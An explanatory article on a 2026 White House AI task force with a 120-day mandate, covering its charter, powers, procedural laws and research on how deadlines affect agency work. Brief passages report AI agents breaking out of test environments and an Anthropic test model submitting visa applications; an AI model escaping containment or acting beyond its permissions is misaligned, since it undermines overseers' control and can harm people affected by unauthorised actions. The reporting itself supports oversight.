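# What a 120-day federal review of AI can produce

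## The White House task force with 120 days to report on AI

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of senior United States officials that President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026. It coordinates federal policy on artificial intelligence and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks, its opportunities, and what the federal government's responsibility should be. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". Researchers usually use that term only for machines that outperform people at nearly everything, so the task force covers more than its name suggests.

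Governments often respond to a disaster or an unfamiliar technology by appointing a group and asking it for advice by a set date. How far that advice can lower the risks from AI depends partly on what the group's instructions allow and partly on who acts on it.

A mandate is the written instruction that sets what a body must do, by when, and with what powers. It may be a statute, a presidential order or a charter, which sets out a task force's purpose, members, duties and end date. A time-limited review is a government study that must report by a fixed date, after which the body that carried it out usually disbands. The deliverable is what the body must produce by that date. For most reviews it is a report, though it can also be a plan, a standard or a decision.

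Such a report contains findings, which describe how things are, and recommendations, which describe what someone should do. To take two invented examples, "AI companies disclose most serious incidents more than a month late" would be a finding if someone had the data to support it, and "Congress should require disclosure within three days" would be a recommendation. New evidence can overturn a finding. A recommendation depends on findings, but also on what its writers value and what they think the government will accept. It has no effect until someone with the necessary power decides to follow it. That decision is called adoption, and carrying out the recommended action is called implementation. A body that can only make recommendations cannot adopt or implement them itself.

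### The announcement

Trump announced the task force in a social media post on a Sunday, five days after leaders of AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge. He said its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of Americans (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). He promised that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure such as power and banking. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, not to Congress.

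News coverage mentioned the report from the first weekend. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the group will complete a report within 120 days that sets out the risks and opportunities of AI and "determines the federal government's responsibility". That is a lot to ask of an advisory report, because the president, the agencies and Congress would have to accept the task force's view of what the government should be responsible for.

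Jay Clayton chairs the task force. He is the director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and the press also calls him Trump's "AI czar", an informal title for the person who pulls the administration's AI policy together. There are three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
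- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who directs the Office of Personnel Management, in effect the federal government's human resources department.

Besides these four, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Ruberry also lists the defense secretary and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar before Clayton. Nearly all the members named hold government posts, so outside expertise has to come through consultation or commissioned studies.

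These people disagree about regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes Bessent and Wiles as working behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models that the Commerce Department already manages. Sacks and Michael, she writes, are instead wary that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor told her that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, though in the same interview he accepted that people in the administration hold different views. A group this divided may well settle on what all its members can sign, which would favour modest proposals, such as better reporting of incidents, over a new regulator.

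Kupor told Curi that he does not want the report to be a "Ph.D. dissertation". He thinks the worst mistake would be to assume a "static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it, because the technology would change and the scheme would have unintended effects. He suggested that different federal agencies might each end up regulating a part of AI. Two days after the announcement, it was too early to know what the group would recommend to the president.

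### The charter and the first meeting

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on Thursday, 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the charter directs the task force to respond to threats from AI, prevent "overregulation" and improve the government's response "under existing authorities". Accounts of the charter's wording, including AFP's, go back to a story by the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Clayton. The Journal published it the day before Trump's announcement and twelve days before the group adopted the charter, so the final text may differ.

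Two of those phrases narrow the review from the start. "Existing authorities" are the powers that current law gives the president and federal agencies. A task force working within them will look first at what the FTC, the Justice Department or the Pentagon can do now, and only later, if at all, at what Congress might add. Using the word "overregulation" prejudges a question that the report could have left open. Clayton told the Journal that the group would assess risks and opportunities while preventing the kind of overregulation that stifles innovation. Reviewers with those instructions can still conclude that AI needs more rules, but they would have to explain why the new rules were not excessive.

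At the same meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST. This council is itself an advisory body. Trump set it up through Executive Order 14177, and the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes its work as advising the president and providing recommendations. Gold gives the study's three areas:

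- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", which are uses of a technology that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- "model control and accountability", which presumably covers whether developers can keep their systems within intended limits and who answers for it when they fail.

PCAST's conclusions are therefore two steps from any decision, because the council advises the task force, which advises the president. Sacks will lead the study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). If Ruberry's membership list is right, Sacks will be advising a group he belongs to, and Curi describes him as one of its members more sceptical of regulation. This is a reason to read closely how the study weighs the burden of a rule against the harm it would prevent, though it is not evidence that the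 study will be slanted.

The rest of the work went to three committees, which Clayton described on CNBC the next day. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response. According to a White House summary of the meeting quoted by Reuters, his task is to develop "protocols and mechanisms for labs to provide early warnings" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety limits). Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure. He had already told Curi that he would begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries for their views. Ferguson leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility. Separately, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on putting the White House Accord into practice.

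AI's effects on jobs and the economy fall outside the three committees and the three areas of the PCAST study, none of which mentions employment by name. Clayton said that the Department of Labor would receive reports on those effects, so the February report may not cover AI and work at length.

### The November meeting

Members met again on Thursday, 12 November. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes two subjects of the meeting, based on an administration spokesperson's statement to Reuters. Michael reported progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both subjects follow from a summer in which AI agents broke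 out of test environments and companies often disclosed this weeks or months later.

The task force is doing more than writing a report, and its more useful product may be a reporting channel between laboratories and the government. The channel could start working before the 120 days are over if the companies agree to use it, and no one would need to adopt a recommendation first.

Legal protection for those who report is harder to arrange. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets businesses exchange information about threats with each other and with the government, and it exempts their defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. Constantin noted in November that the act would expire the following month. Only Congress can renew it, so the task force can do no more than recommend renewal or broader protection for companies that disclose an attack.

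### When the report is due

The report's due date depends on when the 120 days began. AFP and Ruberry both reported the 120-day deadline on the weekend of the announcement, before the group had met. Counting from 4 October 2026, the report is due on Monday, 1 February 2027. Gold, however, writes that the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, and Stan (2026) counts the same way in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Counting from 15 October, the report is due on Friday, 12 February 2027.

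The later date has better support. The White House summary that Reuters cites describes the first meeting as formally establishing the group for 120 days, which ties the period to the charter. But that phrase is about how long the task force exists, while the October reports are about when its report is due. If the same 120 days apply to both, the task force ends on the day its report is due, and its committees will no longer exist to press for the recommendations unless Trump extends them. The officials would stay in their ordinary posts.

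On 5 December, 51 days had passed since the charter's adoption and 69 remained. PCAST has less time, because the task force needs to read the risk study before using it.

### What the mandate does not contain

Press accounts of the task force's charter and meetings mention no power to make rules, license models or compel evidence. Without the power to make rules, the task force cannot make a good safety practice a legal duty. Without licensing power, it cannot require a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It can ask the company to wait, but the company can decline. The lack of power to compel evidence probably matters most to the report, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of what the government would want to know about them, including failures during internal testing. The task force will learn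 what those companies choose to tell it and what other agencies already know and are willing to pass on.

The available evidence suggests that the task force cannot make or enforce rules, though the charter's full text would be better evidence than the absence of such powers from news stories. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026), published the day after the announcement, notes that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. Stan, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, writes that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The strongest evidence comes from Clayton, who was describing to CNBC how the government would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies. He named the FTC and the Justice Department as the enforcers, but not the task force.

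The task force's members keep the powers of their regular offices, which gives the group more weight than a panel of outside experts would have. In the week of the first meeting, Clayton, Ferguson, Kupor and Michael warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". The group's first case, according to Stan, concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force itself could not punish a company that ignored the warning, but Ferguson's commission might, if the conduct broke a law it already enforces.

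## What a charter, an executive order and a statute can each require

The Super Intelligence Force works under a charter. A president can also order a review by memorandum or executive order, and Congress can require one by statute. Any of the four can set a 120-day deadline, but they differ in who has to obey and in what anyone can do if the report is late.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce the deadline | How it ends |
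|---|---|---|---|
| Task force charter | The group's members and staff | Whoever created the group | On its end date, or sooner if its creator disbands the group |
| Presidential memorandum | The officials it addresses | The president | When a president withdraws it |
| Executive order | Executive branch officials and agencies | The president | When a president revokes it |
| Act of Congress | Anyone Congress names, including private companies | Congress, and sometimes the courts | On an expiry date in the act, or by repeal |

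A charter is the weakest of the three. It organizes a group that someone has already decided to create, but gives it no authority over outside agencies. If the task force's report is late, only Trump and his chief of staff are in a position to object, and they may prefer to grant more time.

Presidential memoranda and executive orders are both written instructions to the executive branch and carry the same legal force. The main difference is that the government must print most executive orders in the Federal Register, its daily journal, but prints a memorandum there only if the president asks. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024) reprints a June 2010 memorandum in which President Barack Obama told agency heads to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees. He gave the White House budget office 90 days to issue proposed guidance but set no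 deadline for the final guidance, which was to follow public comment.

Executive orders often assign a deadline to one named official, who then has to answer for it. The June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the budget director 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programme had money for developers of AI that detects software vulnerabilities. It gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the post Kupor holds, 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. An order like this can impose duties on an AI company only if the president is using a power that Congress has already granted.

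Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and in a later order in the U.S. Code told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had issued under it. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a guide for Congress by its own research service, reports that Biden, on his first day in office, revoked a June 2019 Trump order that told agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees they had set up at their own discretion. The guide adds that no executive order can close a committee that Congress created by statute.

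The main advantage of an act of Congress is its permanence. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the annual defence policy act, assigns a Pentagon committee several questions about advanced AI, including how adversaries might use it. The deputy secretary of defense must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, one day before the earliest possible due date for the task force's report. Only Congress can change the Pentagon's deadline, while Trump can extend his task force at any time.

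Courts can sometimes enforce a statutory deadline. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires but the agency has not taken. Judges have been much less willing to do this for reports to Congress, because Congress can itself hold hearings or withhold money.

### The clause that keeps outsiders out of court

Executive orders and presidential memoranda usually close with a paragraph that denies outsiders any right to sue over them. Obama's 2010 memorandum, which uses the standard wording, gives nobody a right, "substantive or procedural", that a court could enforce "at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Substantive rights concern what someone receives, such as a grant or a published report, and procedural rights concern how officials must treat them, for example by consulting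 them first. The phrase "at law or in equity" covers both money damages and court orders to act.

Suppose an executive order called for a public report on AI risk within 120 days and required the report's writers to consult consumer groups. A consumer group that was left out could complain to the press or to Congress, but it could not use the order to get a judge to reopen the review. Likewise, a safety organization could complain if the report was late, but it could not use the order to get a judge to enforce the deadline.

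Despite the clause, if an agency carries out an order by issuing a rule that breaks a statute, the affected companies can challenge the rule under that statute. The clause matters most for reviews, where the only complaint is usually a missed deadline and no statute supports it.

### Four kinds of deliverable

What a review can finish in 120 days depends mostly on what its mandate tells it to produce.

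- A **study** describes a problem and may recommend a response. Nobody has to do anything because of it.
- A **plan** sets out who in the government will do what, and by when. It can direct officials if the president approves it, but it gives them no new powers.
- **Guidance** or a **standard** describes how to do something well, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract makes them follow it.
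- A **binding rule** has the force of law, and an agency can penalize those who break it. Only a body to which Congress has given rulemaking power can issue one.

No general law sets a minimum time for writing a study or a plan inside the government. Required waiting periods apply when the government takes advice from an outside committee, sends the same questions to many parties, or makes a rule.

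### The waiting periods in three procedural laws

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs committees that advise the federal government and include people from outside it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them and presidential directives 3%.

Under the Act, a committee may not meet or take any action until its charter has been filed. The charter must state the committee's duties, its costs, whom it reports to and, if it will last less than two years, when it ends. The committee's meetings must be open to the public, and it must keep detailed minutes. The Act requires only "timely notice" of each meeting in the Federal Register, but *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, long set this at 15 calendar days before the meeting, or fewer in exceptional circumstances.

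The current regulations, in the General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), require an agency that sets up a committee on its own initiative to justify the committee in writing, then publish a notice at least seven days before filing the charter. The seven-day requirement does not apply to a committee that the president orders. Even with both notice periods, a new committee could hold its first meeting within about a month, so this law does not rule out a 120-day study. Finding members and vetting them for conflicts of interest probably takes longer than the notices.

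The Paperwork Reduction Act is a bigger obstacle, and it applies to the White House as well as to the agencies. Before the government may ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, it must publish the proposed questions and take comments for 60 days. It then sends them to the budget office for approval and publishes a second notice, which gives the public at least another 30 days to comment. The process therefore takes at least 90 days, and it can take 120 because the budget office has up to 60 days to decide after receiving the request. If the task force had published a questionnaire on 15 October, the day it adopted its charter, it might not have received permission to send it until 12 February, when the report is due on the later count.

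These rules cover voluntary surveys too. They could affect Kupor's committee, which plans to ask four industries for their views. He can hold as many open conversations as he likes, but a standard form for ten banks would need clearance. There are ways around the wait:

- The government can ask nine companies or fewer. There are few developers of frontier models, so for them this may be enough.
- It can publish an open request for comments and let anyone reply. That is quick, but the people who answer choose themselves, and no one can calculate from their replies how common a problem is.
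- It can ask for emergency clearance. The accepted grounds include likely public harm and the risk of missing a deadline set by a statute or a court. A deadline set by the president is not on that list.

Binding rules take longest. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, consider the comments, and then normally wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The Act sets no minimum for the comment period, but Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review of regulations since 1993, recommends at least 60 days in most cases. Those two periods total 90 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and read the comments. The White House can also take up to 90 days to review an important rule before the agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final.

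The General Services Administration (GSA) changed the regulations on advisory committees twice in two years, by different routes. It proposed the first set of changes on 2 November 2023 and gave the public 60 days to comment (Federal Register, 2023). The final version appeared 168 days after the proposal, on 18 April 2024 (General Services Administration, *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision*, 2025). At that pace, a rule proposed on the day the task force adopted its charter would be ready on 1 April 2027. A rule telling AI companies how to handle dangerous models would attract far more opposition than one about committee paperwork, and probably lawsuits.

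The General Services Administration (GSA) made the second change without a comment period, and it took effect on the day of publication, 16 December 2025. GSA relied on an exemption for rules about agency management and public property, which an agency could not use to regulate AI developers. Rules that involve military or foreign affairs have a separate exemption, and an agency can skip the comment period in an emergency if it can persuade a court that it had good cause.

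Agencies can mostly skip these steps for guidance, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment. They can also issue voluntary technical standards without these steps, but they often invite comments anyway because a standard that engineers dislike will not get much use. A 120-day review can therefore finish a study or a plan, and could publish a first version of some guidance. It could also draft a rule for an agency to propose, but an ordinary rule is very unlikely to be in force by the end of the review.

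### Which part of the task force's work must be public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover a group whose members all hold full-time or permanent part-time federal jobs. If only such officials sit on the task force and its three committees, they can meet in private and publish nothing. PCAST, the council writing the risk study, has outside members and must follow the Act.

The White House seems to read the law this way. A committee under the Act cannot meet until it has filed its charter, but the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. This is only indirect evidence, since someone could have filed the charter earlier.

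A single member who is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee is generally enough to bring a group under the Act, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain. Ruberry's list of task force members includes David Sacks. If he is a full member and not such an employee, the task force would have a hard time claiming the exemption. If he only attends as the leader of the PCAST study, the exemption probably applies.

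A similar dispute reached the courts after Vice President Dick Cheney led a group of officials that wrote a national energy policy in 2001. The Sierra Club and Judicial Watch argued that the group should have opened its records because energy executives had taken part so closely that they were members in practice. In 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government, holding that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. Under that test, the task force can invite AI executives to its meetings and hear them at length without opening the meetings to the public.

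It can also consult outsiders one at a time. GSA's regulations exempt listening sessions, roundtables and meetings with trade associations that already have a position to present. The law applies once the same outsiders meet regularly and agree on joint recommendations. For example, a standing panel of laboratory safety chiefs that voted on advice for Clayton would need its own charter and public meetings.

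A small group of PCAST members can draft the study in private if it reports to the full council and not directly to a federal official. If Sacks's group sent its draft straight to the task force, it would lose its exemption from meeting in public. An older version of the regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?* (2010), also required a drafting group to meet in public if the parent committee would adopt its work without further discussion. Normally, the full council would discuss the study at a meeting announced in the Federal Register. With 15 days' notice, a meeting on 12 February would need an announcement by 28 January, and the task force needs the study well before that.

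The president or an agency head can still close part of such a meeting for certain reasons, including to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must put the reasons in writing. The sessions on cyberattacks and biological weapons are obvious candidates for closure. There is less reason to close the session on whether developers can control their models, although companies may say that their test results are trade secrets.

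As director of national intelligence, Clayton can also exempt a committee that his office establishes or "utilizes" if he determines that national security prevents it from complying. GSA defines utilizing a committee as exercising actual management or control over it. Trump established PCAST, and asking it for a study does not amount to managing it, so this exemption would be hard to justify.

The choice of body also affects what happens after publication. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report to the president, he or his delegate has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. This duty doesn't apply to the task force's own report if the group is outside the Act, and it might not apply to PCAST's study if that goes only to the task force.

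### Subpoena power

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If the recipient refuses, the body that issued it can ask a court to enforce it, and defying the court can bring fines or jail. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas themselves. Other federal bodies need a statute that gives them subpoena power, which a president cannot grant by executive order or charter. President Lyndon Johnson set up the Warren Commission by executive order in November 1963 to investigate the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but it could not compel witnesses until Congress passed a resolution two weeks later.

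Congress could do the same for the task force, though nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone has asked it to. Some task force members lead agencies that have their own compulsory powers. Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies, but only for its own legal purposes and under its own procedures.

Without a subpoena, the task force has to ask for most of the evidence its report needs to be useful. This includes internal incident logs, safety test results for unreleased models, outside security audits, and permission to interview employees without a company lawyer in the room. According to Gold, the White House announcement promised that the task force would "engage with frontier model developers" throughout its work. A developer can engage by sending a slide presentation and leave out a test that went badly, and the task force may never learn about the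 test. Lying is riskier, because it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to federal officials on a matter that affects their work, even when the answer is voluntary.

Disclosure rules may make companies more cautious with PCAST than with the task force. The public can inspect documents that an advisory committee receives unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies, such as the one for confidential business information. A company might show Michael an embarrassing incident log in a private meeting but hesitate to give it to PCAST, where the company would have to rely on that exemption to keep the log from competitors and reporters. The council writing the risk study could therefore see less of the evidence than the officials who commissioned it.

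## Deadlines: how often they are met and what they do to the work

When a deadline arrives, an agency may have finished the deliverable, may be late, or may have submitted a document that has the right title but does not answer the question in the mandate. Checking the submission date is enough to identify a late report, but someone who knows the subject has to read the whole document to tell whether it answers the question. Most published completion rates do not involve such a reading.

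Some tasks are also much easier to finish than others, and a count of completed tasks would not show the difference. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to counter state AI laws, gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a group that would challenge those laws in court. Pam Bondi set it up by memo on 9 January 2026, a day early, and would have met the deadline even if the group had never filed a lawsuit. The order also gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state laws and identify the ones that were too burdensome. That takes a lot of legal reading, though a rushed version could still meet the deadline.

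### Deadlines in earlier AI laws and orders

The White House budget office met a presidential deadline for AI guidance after missing an earlier one set by Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave the office 270 days, until September 2021, to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guidance still did not exist, according to ExecutiveGov. By then Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the budget office 150 days to produce guidance on the same subject. The office issued it on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed by the order and two and a half years after Congress's deadline.

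The budget office works for the president, not for Congress, and the president's staff tracked the order's tasks. The office had also started writing the guidance before the 150 days began, and it published a draft two days after Biden signed the order. With most of the work already done, the deadline was much easier to meet.

Order 14110 is the best-documented test of AI tasks with deadlines. GAO counts over 100 requirements in it. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had met all of the initial 90-day requirements, according to Government Executive (2024), and in October it made a similar claim for the whole first year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) independently examines 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024, and finds that agencies had fully implemented them all.

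GAO found that agencies had implemented every requirement it checked, but those made up only about an eighth of the order, and probably not the hardest eighth. Agencies could complete most of these management and hiring tasks without help from outside the government. GAO also reported their status as of June, so a task finished two months late would still count as implemented. One requirement led to a jobs page on the government's AI website, which had passed on about 2,300 applications by February 2024. Budget office officials told GAO that the government had hired more than 150 people into AI and related roles since the order, which is better evidence of progress than the existence of the page.

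Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The budget office replaced its guidance that April, so the document Congress had waited so long for was in force for about a year.

There is no equally good count of deadlines met since then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 AI requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance, but that figure does not show how many have been met. The December 2023 audit had found a more basic problem. The White House science office had not specified which agencies had to meet certain requirements, so no agency could be late in meeting them. At least one large deliverable for which Trump put a named official in charge came close to its deadline. He asked for the 2025 AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on day 181.

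### NSPM-11 and its eleven deadlines

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is closer to the task force in both date and personnel. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it aims to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies and to harden their systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

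The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets eleven dated tasks. Four were due within 90 days, by 3 September:

- an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex;
- a roadmap for giving the agencies enough computing power.

The other seven were due within 120 days, by Saturday, 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. As worded, some require much more work than others.

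| Task due on 3 October 2026 | About the least that would satisfy the wording |
|---|---|
| Review and update procurement so that agencies get the newest models from several vendors | A revised purchasing procedure at each agency |
| Develop partnerships with companies to protect their AI from theft | Agreements with a few willing companies |
| Initiate exchanges of data and models between agencies | A first exchange, however small |
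| Initiate efforts to establish a reserve of outside AI experts | A planning meeting |
| Develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff | A course that staff have started to take |
| Develop a joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | A draft in the hands of four White House officials |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | A draft in the hands of two of those officials |

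The instruction to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of experts is very weak, because an official could report it as done on 3 October without having recruited anyone. The curriculum is harder to fake, because "implement" means somebody has to teach it.

There seems to be no public tally of which tasks the agencies finished, partly because of the memorandum itself. The annex is classified, and the risk strategy and testing methods go to White House officials for review "prior to publication", but the memorandum sets no publication date. Agencies could therefore meet the deadlines for the strategy and the methods without publishing either.

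Clayton's office shares responsibility for six of the seven 120-day tasks, and Kupor's office leads the seventh, the reserve of experts. If the risk strategy and the testing methods exist, the chair of the task force already has access to two documents directly relevant to its report. The task force might then be able to build on work that others began before its own deadline period started, as the budget office did in 2024.

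NSPM-11 requires agency heads to review their updated guidance every year, so they can fill gaps left by a rushed first version. Press accounts of the charter mention no similar review after its 120 days.

### How often agencies miss a date set by Congress

The record on AI deadlines is short, and the White House assessed much of it itself. The record on regulatory deadlines is longer. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015) collected more than 4,320 deadlines that Congress had set for 58 agencies, almost 2,700 of them with enough information to check whether the agency had acted in time. Between 1995 and 2014, agencies met 46% to 51% of the deadlines, depending on which kinds were included, and missed more than 1,400. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set.

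If anything, his method overstates how often the agencies met their deadlines. He counted temporary rules as finished ones, and where the records gave only a month, he chose dates that put the agency on time. The agencies also reported their own due dates.

Atherley attributes the gap between court and congressional deadlines partly to enforcement, since a judge can punish an agency for ignoring an order, while Congress rarely follows up. That is plausible, but court deadlines may also be more realistic. A judge usually hears from the agency about how long the work will take, and many court deadlines come from settlements the agency signed. Congress often demands action within two years, although agencies need 500 to 600 days on average just to finalize a rule they have already proposed.

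Mastrodimos (2023) calls agency delay "a chronic problem". Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies sometimes never issue a required rule.

A report should be much easier to deliver on time than a regulation because it needs no comment period. Political agreement should also help. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014, shows that Congress sets more deadlines for rules when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The paper's explanation is that deadlines should work better when the people who set them agree with the people who have to meet them. Trump set this deadline for his own appointees, and his chief of staff receives the report. The task force therefore seems likely to deliver it in February or within a few weeks of then.

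### What agencies drop to be on time

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines make agencies only modestly faster. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to use interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. A deadline may therefore affect an agency's procedures more than its speed. When a statutory deadline leads an agency to skip a required procedure, many courts excuse it, so agencies may learn to use deadlines to avoid public comment.

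None of this proves that the resulting rules are worse. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, and an agency might have handled some of those differently anyway. Drug approval comes close to providing what researchers need to find out how deadlines affect quality: many similar decisions, some made close to a deadline and some not, and a way to tell later which were mistakes.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

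Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies and required it to decide faster in return. The FDA had six months to decide on priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months, later cut to ten, for standard drugs. It had to meet these deadlines for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

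Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no peak in month six before the 1992 law, which is strong evidence that the agency was working to the deadline.

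They then asked whether the drugs the FDA approved just in time turned out to be less safe. They took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. The comparison adjusted for each drug's priority status, the disease it treated, how many drugs for that disease already existed, and the company's experience with the FDA. The just-in-time drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Companies were also more likely to stop selling some form of a just-in-time drug, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

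The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Raising the chance from 5% to 15%, for example, multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

In March 2008, Carpenter and other co-authors published an earlier version of the result linking drug approvals near the deadline to safety problems. The FDA said it could not replicate their numbers, and one of its officials objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline (*On-deadline drug data disputed*, Fierce Pharma). That July, Carpenter published corrected figures, which showed severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, compared with 14% and 3% originally (*Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, KFF Health News).

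The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings and said that the FDA had missed many more. With about two dozen cases, a few such errors can change the size of the effect considerably.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper also contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they reran the analysis with corrected data and more control variables, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in defending his agency and Carpenter had an interest in defending his finding. The bunching of approvals before the deadline is well established, and it could plausibly cause harm, but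 that has not been proven.

Later evidence supports the idea that rushed reviews are worse, but it does not settle the argument about the FDA's review deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at dates that have no legal force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, with a rise before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Drugs approved in these busy periods were later linked to more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths.

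Cohen and colleagues tested some innocent explanations. They found that the December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and that companies did not seem to time their applications to reach reviewers at the end of the year. They think reviewers were rushing to finish pending work before the year ended. Their measure of harm can overstate the risks of popular drugs, which generate more reports simply by having more users, although they also ran checks that adjusted for use in the United States. They also note that a rushed approval could help more patients than it harms if regulators are normally too cautious.

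### How far a policy review resembles a drug review

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target date combined with a penalty for missing it. By that definition the task force barely has a deadline, because nobody loses funding if the report arrives in March. The pressure to cut corners should therefore be weaker than it was at the FDA.

A task force that is running out of time on a policy report can drop a chapter, describe a dispute without resolving it, or recommend further study, whereas an FDA reviewer has to decide on the drug in the application. Rushing is therefore more likely to make the report vague than wrong. This failure is hard to detect because a vague report contains few statements that later events could contradict.

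Errors in a policy report also take longer to discover than errors in a drug approval, and they are harder to trace. When a drug is dangerous, reports of harm to patients accumulate. If the task force underestimates the risk that developers lose control of a model, several other people have to act on its advice, or fail to act, before any harm follows, and no one will have a comparison group of reports written without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues argue that, for agencies in general, anyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and appears slowly. This probably applies even more strongly to a report, whose authors may have left office by the time anyone can judge it.

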